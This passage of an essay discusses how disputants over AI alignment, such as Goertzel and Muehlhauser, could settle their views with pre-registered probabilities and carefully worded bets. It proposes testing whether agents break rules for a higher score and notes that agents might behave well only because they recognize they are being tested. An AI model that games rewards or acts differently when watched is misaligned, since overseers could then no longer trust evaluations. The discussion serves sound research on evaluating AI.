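A planned comparison would test Goertzel's view better than an accident does. Researchers could train two groups of equally capable agents, one with ordinary methods and one with the upbringing he recommends, and give both a chance to break rules for a higher score. Both sides might expect the second group to behave better at first, but they should disagree about whether its advantage lasts as the agents become more capable. If Goertzel gave a 75% probability to the advantage lasting through three more generations of models and Muehlhauser gave 25%, either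 result would favour one of them by three to one.

This experiment would test the most capable agents available, which are still not superhuman. The agents might also behave well because they recognize that they are being tested. Muehlhauser should therefore say beforehand how he would interpret good behaviour. Otherwise, he could use this explanation to dismiss any result he disliked.

### Explaining a result afterwards

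Critics may object that partial tests never settle anything, because a clever defender can explain any result. Goertzel and the institute, for example, could each explain an AI's behavior whether it was good or bad.

Recording probabilities in advance limits how much credit someone can claim for explaining any result, because the chances of good and bad behaviour have to add up to 100%. Someone who wants to explain both equally well has to give each 50%. If a rival gives bad behaviour 80% and the AI behaves badly, the rival gains by 80/50, or 1.6 to 1. If the AI behaves well, the rival loses by 50/20, or 2.5 to 1. The person who said 50% can still explain the result afterwards, but can't claim to have predicted it better than someone who took a risk and was right.

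For a partial test to work, the disputants have to write down their probabilities, the exact wording of the question, a deadline, who will judge the outcome, and what each of them will believe about the main question after a "yes" and after a "no". Christiano did much of this for the mathematics bet, but part of it shows how easily the wording can go wrong. He also gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the contest's hardest problem, as defined by a mechanical rule. Commenters pointed out that the rule could select a problem that was hard for students but easy for a machine, and he conceded that they might well be right.

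Both people also have to state their probabilities in advance. Yudkowsky gave none for the hardest problem, so its solution could have counted against Christiano's forecast but couldn't have shown whose view was better. Someone whose theory makes no unusual predictions about the next few years can honestly give the same probabilities as everyone else. The theory may still be true, but its defender shouldn't then cite those years as evidence for it.

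People who disagree but aren't ready to bet can start with an exercise that a commenter suggested in the 2012 thread. When they can't run a test, they each say what result they would expect from it. This can reveal that they were only using words differently. The commenter also considered it a sign that something is wrong if people notice they are already protecting their view against one of the possible results.
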